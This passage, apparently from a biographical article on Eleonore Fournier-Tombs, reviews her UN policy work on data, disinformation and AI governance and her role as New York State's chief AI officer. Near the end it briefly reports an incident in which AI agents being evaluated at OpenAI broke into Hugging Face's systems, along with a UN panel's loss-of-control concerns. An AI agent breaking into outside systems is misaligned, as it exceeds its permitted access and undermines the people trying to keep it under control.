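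The 2023 brief recommends drawing on varied sources, labelling synthetic data, publishing measures of its quality and using real data where possible. It also calls for global quality standards and a working group on the subject within the UN's efforts on AI. The preference for real data is the most important of these recommendations, because researchers need data from real village women to check whether synthetic data represents them accurately.

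### Data across borders

Countries can also fill data gaps with real data from other countries. In *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) argue that AI needs varied data from many countries and that conflicting national rules make that data harder to obtain. They are particularly critical of data localisation, which requires companies to store or process data inside a country. They argue that it raises costs and splits the internet into national territories.

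They propose common data protection standards and mutual recognition, under which countries accept one another's safeguards even if their laws differ. Macau is a small example of exchange between different legal systems. During the pandemic, it launched a health code system that could transfer health data across jurisdictions, although its privacy rules differ from mainland China's.

After criticising data localization, Marwala and colleagues make "promote data localization" the third of the brief's ten headline recommendations. The two positions are compatible if only the most sensitive records must stay in the country, and they say that rules should depend on how sensitive the data is. But a minister who read only the recommendations could conclude the opposite of the brief's main argument.

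India is one of the brief's two main examples of data localisation, but the information about it was out of date. The brief describes a bill under consideration that would restrict data transfers abroad. India had withdrawn that bill in 2022 and, two months before the brief appeared, passed a different law that generally allows transfers except to countries the government blocks.

Marwala and colleagues expect freer data flows to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but data is worth most to those with the computers and engineers to use it. A health ministry that lets its records leave the country may later have to buy a product built from them. The brief recommends investment in infrastructure and skills, which would help. Without that investment, a poor country has some reason to keep its data until it can negotiate a better price.

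### Disinformation in conflicts

In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Disinformation and Conflict* (2023), Fournier-Tombs, Brubaker and Albrecht examine the role of disinformation in conflict, with a focus on sub-Saharan Africa. They define disinformation as false or misleading information meant to deceive and cause harm. Disinformation had already fuelled conflicts through social media for years, and they argue that generative AI has made it more aggressive.

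United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence and deliberation* summarises four risks from the brief: invented reports of violence, false information from governments, false claims about peacekeepers and aid workers, and the use of tools such as ChatGPT to produce disinformation. Only the last requires generative AI. A person can invent an attack by giving a real video the wrong location, which costs nothing and may be harder to detect than a fake video. AI still matters in such cases because social media ranking systems help determine how widely the video spreads.

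Software that detects artificial images will not flag a genuine video with a false caption. A UN peacekeeping mission therefore also needs local staff who can recognise the street in the video, and the community must trust them enough to believe them when they identify it.

### AI agents in political debate

In *An Ethical Grey Zone*, a November 2024 essay for the ethics institute Carnegie Council, Fournier-Tombs returned to the subject of the doctorate. The thesis had used machines to assess political discussion between people. The essay is about what happens when AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, join the discussion.

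An agent can support a debate between people, for instance as a moderator or translator, but it may distort what they said, remove the wrong comments or leave agreed actions out of its summary. It can also take part alongside people, and may then introduce harmful ideas. Agents can also debate in place of people, perhaps as their "digital twins". Fournier-Tombs thinks people could then lose some control over their society, as well as the social bonds that form when they talk to one another.

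Pol.is, one of her examples of a tool already in use, does far less by itself than the agents she describes. The online platform asks participants to vote on one another's short statements, then groups the participants by how they vote. This is essentially statistical clustering, much like the method used in the thesis to sort comments by topic.

The Discourse Quality Index, on which she based her thesis, would not detect the problems she raises. A chatbot can earn a top score with a single comment that gives two complete reasons, acknowledges an opponent and offers a compromise. The index does not measure sincerity. That was reasonable when every speaker was a person with a stake in the outcome, but an AI agent may have no stake, or may serve someone who stays hidden.

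The essay identifies risks better than it resolves them. Fournier-Tombs says that responsible use "may be possible in some cases", but does not say which. She ends by asking researchers and policymakers to agree on ethical principles, although three years earlier she had dismissed such principles at the UN because nobody could enforce them. The UNU post on deliberation is more specific, proposing that agents log how they reach decisions and that independent auditors review the logs.

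UNU-CPR has since tried something close to a digital twin. In Columbia SIPA's *AI Agents in Global Governance*, a researcher at the centre describes "Ask Amina/Ask Abdalla", a test of AI characters that represent the experiences of refugees and combatants on the Sudan–Chad border. Each character combines a 3D avatar with a language model that draws on selected material. Characters representing opposing groups could debate a policy before officials consult the communities themselves.

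Officials might use such a debate to find obvious flaws in a plan. But no refugee chose Amina as a representative, and the only way to know whether her answers are accurate is to ask refugees the same questions. Amina is a form of synthetic data, so the advice Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors gave in 2023 to use real data where possible applies here too. An aid agency can usually collect real data in a refugee camp it can reach.

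## The UN advisory body on AI and the move to New York State, 2023–2026

In August 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would convene a group of outside experts to advise on governing AI worldwide. UNU-CPR soon published *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note on the choices the group would face. Fournier-Tombs wrote it with Muznah Siddiqui of UNU-CPR, Castets-Renard, and Valère Ndior, a law professor at the University of Western Brittany. The note drew on a workshop held that July with more than 30 academics and UN staff.

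They focused on rules for states and companies. On the UN's own use of AI, they called only for more detail on the 2022 ethical principles, which was much milder than the binding internal regulation Fournier-Tombs had proposed in 2021.

### Building blocks for a global institution

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues argue that the UN should lead because AI's risks cross borders, and because national and regional rules will overlap or leave gaps unless someone coordinates them. They go too far when they write that states cannot regulate AI independently, since China's rules on generative AI had taken effect a month before the note's date. A fairer claim is that a national law gives little protection against harm that starts in another country.

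To show what a global institution could look like, they divided three existing ones into 13 parts that governments could combine. The three were the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

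The central part would be a convention, a treaty stating broad principles, based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. More specific standards on subjects such as hardware or labour would follow. An assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years and elect a smaller council, which would approve proposals from a technical commission. Scientists would write regular assessments of AI. A human rights mechanism would advise, monitor and perhaps receive complaints.

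Fournier-Tombs and colleagues left four decisions to Guterres's experts. One was how to make rules for a technology that keeps changing. They disagree with the many people who conclude that such rules have to be vague and voluntary. They point out that "agile" work in software means releasing and revising a product in short cycles. A treaty could stay fixed while working groups regularly revised the standards under it, and scientists could report every year or more often, whereas the IPCC takes five to seven years. They also suggest that the system might have to stop requiring consensus. That would be faster, but a country that expects to lose votes can refuse to join, and the countries with the largest AI companies have the most to lose.

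They want companies and civil society groups to contribute to meetings but not vote, because governments, unlike companies, answer to citizens. They are less definite about how a UN system would fit with national, regional and other international efforts, and whether it should cover military AI. They note that many people thought leaving out arms control would be a mistake, but that separate and overlapping bodies were also possible.

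In the note, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues firmly prefer UN leadership but have a weaker preference about its form. They say that a new AI body is not the only way forward, and they see many advantages in an earlier UN advisory board's idea of a broader Global Commission that would also deal with data, the internet and future technologies.

They did not estimate what this would cost or which states would accept it. They also described the organs of the three models in more detail than the sources of their power. States follow ICAO's standards largely because their airlines could otherwise lose access to foreign airports. An AI body with the same council and assembly would not have that leverage.

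### The advisory body and the Research Lead

The UN advisory body on AI started work on 26 October 2023 with a one-year mandate. Guterres selected its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the body's web page, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was also a member. All members served in a personal capacity, so company executives had the same standing as everyone else. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues had opposed giving executives equal standing in a body that makes rules, but this body could only advise.

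UNU-CPR announced that Fournier-Tombs would be Research Lead, coordinating research support for the advisory body's members on AI's risks, opportunities and governance. She said she hoped to work towards "more nuanced and impactful solutions". The members decided what to recommend and described their final report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full, so its proposals cannot be read as Fournier-Tombs's own views.

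The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI worked fast by UN standards. It met in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in May, and held more than 40 working group meetings. It published an interim report in under two months. The final report came out on 19 September 2024, about three weeks after the deadline in its terms of reference but three days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

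Between the two reports, the members consulted more than 2,000 people. They held 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as health, gender and open-source software, and received over 250 written submissions. The UN technology envoy's office also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries, and nearly nine in ten expected AI adoption to speed up over the next 18 months. The office found these experts through its own contacts and those of the members, so the survey reflects the views of people already close to the process.

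### Seven recommendations

The table pairs each of the seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, with the closest idea in the 2023 note.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Closest idea in the note |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's abilities and risks, with shorter reports in between | Scientific assessments, at least yearly |
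| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year | An assembly of all member states, with votes |
| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | Global standards under a convention |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, computing power and data | Capacity development |
| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot afford computing power, data or tools | None |
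| Global AI data framework | Agree on definitions and standards for training data | None |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | A secretariat, perhaps shared by several agencies |

The overlap is considerable, but it is weak evidence that the note influenced the members. Fournier-Tombs and her colleagues acknowledged that proposals for an IPCC-style panel were already common in 2023.

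The main difference is that the members recommended neither a treaty nor an organisation with its own powers. Their terms of reference had invited detailed proposals for a new international agency. They replied that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They also warned against debating which existing institution to copy, and preferred to ask which functions AI governance needs.

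They use the IAEA to show why copying is difficult. Nuclear weapons need particular materials that are expensive, hard to hide and mostly controlled by states, so inspectors know what to look for. Military uses of AI may be cheap and easy to conceal, and private companies build many of the most capable systems.

The members suggested possible thresholds at which governments might need to think again, including the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, and systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. For the time being, they proposed that experts keep watch. But they admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, and negotiating an agency with inspectors would take years. Waiting for one of these thresholds is therefore risky unless governments prepare earlier.

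### The objection to a central UN role

Critics doubt that the UN can keep up with AI or influence the countries and companies that build it. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises a February 2024 workshop on the interim report, where experts raised both problems. They said that a panel modelled on the IPCC might not suit AI, because the field changes so quickly, while evidence about the climate is fairly stable. They also said that national sovereignty would make enforcement difficult, and that AI companies, unlike airlines, do not have to share information to do business. They thought the UN could be more useful by bringing national AI safety institutes together and agreeing on minimum standards that each country would enforce itself.

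The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN's scientific panel, which the US called "significant overreach". In *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*, Xiong (2026) replies that the UN has always relied less on enforcement than on its authority to state shared goals, as with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the eradication of smallpox. Smallpox is a poor example, because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported that campaign with money, staff or vaccine, whereas on AI the UN lacks the support of the country with most of the leading companies.

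A better reply concerns the countries that other efforts leave out. The advisory body's members looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. These countries will use AI built elsewhere and have little say over it. (The members also reported that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives. This means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which only the G7 countries could join.)

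The charge of overreach is also weak against the panel, because the panel writes reports and has no power over any government or company. It would be more serious against a treaty organisation built from the parts in the 2023 note.

### What the UN had carried out by late 2026

The General Assembly created the scientific panel by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026. The same resolution set up the policy dialogue as a yearly meeting, although the advisory body had wanted two a year. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a week before the first dialogue was due in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

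More than 21 months had passed since the recommendation. The advisory body had limited itself to what the UN could realistically do within a year, so the delay supports the complaint that the UN is slow. The panel has been quicker since then. On 21 September it issued a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

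The brief is also relevant to whether to create an agency. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but the situation it described is close to the first threshold that the advisory body named two years earlier. Governments now have more reason to discuss a stronger institution than in 2024.

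The panel faces a problem of independence as well as speed. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a panel they helped create, but scientists need freedom from those governments to produce sound findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such institutions lose authority when they fail to balance government involvement with scientific independence.

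Progress has been less clear on the other five recommendations, which governments adopted less fully than the two that committed them to reports and meetings. The technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, which partly fulfils the proposal for an AI office, although its remit is wider. In the Global Digital Compact, governments assigned data governance to a working group that deals with data in general. They also asked standards bodies to cooperate and promised partnerships on training and skills. On the proposed fund, they only asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing.

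### Chief AI Officer of New York State

In January 2026, Fournier-Tombs became chief AI officer of New York State, a post in the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), which provides technology to state agencies. StateScoop reported that the state had appointed her predecessor less than a year earlier. That predecessor was Shreya Amin, whose appointment in 2025 as the state's first chief AI officer was reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CDO Magazine's *New York State Appoints Eleonore Fournier-Tombs as Chief AI Officer* (2026) is therefore mistaken in calling the role newly established.

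According to CDO Magazine, Fournier-Tombs's duties are to expand AI training and tools for state employees, refine the state's policy on acceptable use of AI, and improve the way agencies use AI while keeping strong oversight. She also supports Empire AI, a programme the state launched in 2024 to promote AI research.

Fournier-Tombs inherited the acceptable use policy, which ITS had issued in January 2024. It requires staff, not software, to make the final decision when the public is affected. She had wanted internal regulation of this general kind for the UN. It is easier to apply in a state government, where one governor is in charge of most agencies, than across the UN.

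Fournier-Tombs is responsible for how the state uses AI, while a separate new state office, DIGIT, oversees AI developers. DIGIT administers the RAISE Act, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and assess catastrophic risks every quarter. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, would be DIGIT's deputy director and that enforcement would begin in January 2027.

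### Training state employees

The largest public step in her area during 2026 was expanding staff training. On 6 April, Governor Kathy Hochul extended a pilot programme to more than 100,000 state employees, MeriTalk reported. The programme combines a course on responsible AI use with AI Pro, an assistant ITS developed using Google's Gemini model.

Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reported that 41% of the pilot's participants had never used generative AI and 87% had no earlier training. Their confidence in using AI rose by 36% by the end. In *New York Expands AI Training for State Workforce*, McGraw (2026) adds that 75% saved time with AI Pro and 90% felt they understood AI better.

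These results show that employees liked the programme, but not that their work improved or that they could tell when AI Pro was wrong. Greater confidence could even do harm if it led people to check AI Pro's answers less carefully. A better test would give trained and untrained staff the same task, with errors planted in the assistant's output, and count how many each group caught.

New York offers the training to everyone but requires it only in agencies that choose AI Pro, so employees of other agencies can use other AI tools without taking the course. In February 2026, Washington, D.C., made training compulsory for all its employees and contractors.

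It is unclear how much of this is Fournier-Tombs's work. The pilot began in 2025, before she arrived, and the expansion fulfilled a promise Hochul made that year. Her public appearances in 2026 were mostly about her earlier subjects. Carnegie Council lists an April panel on the ethics of AI agents in global governance, where she spoke with Eduardo Albrecht, her co-author on disinformation. It also lists a November symposium that included a session on AI in humanitarian response. She also teaches Data Science for Global Affairs at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, according to the university's School of Professional Studies.

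### How much authority the post carries

On 17 November 2026, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers published a survey of 33 states and territories that gives an idea of what someone in this position can usually do. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) summarised the results, which describe such posts across the country and do not single out New York.

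Of the officials who responded, 72% had jurisdiction over all executive agencies, but only 44% could set AI policies and standards for those agencies on their own. Another 16% shared that power, leaving about 40% with no such power. Just over half could enforce the policies. Most (56%) had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges.

Almost every state already has AI rules. Of the respondents, 97% reported policies or guidance and 83% reported a process for reviewing proposed uses. An officer who cannot enforce these rules depends on agencies to cooperate.

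Most of these posts are also based on an instruction from the state's chief information officer, who can presumably change it just as easily. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), would put the chief AI officer's position, functions and powers into law. The officer would develop statewide AI policies and coordinate how agencies use AI. The Senate passed the bill in May 2025 and again in March 2026, the last step listed by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex in *New York Senate Bill S00933* (2025). To become law, it also needs the Assembly's approval and the governor's signature.
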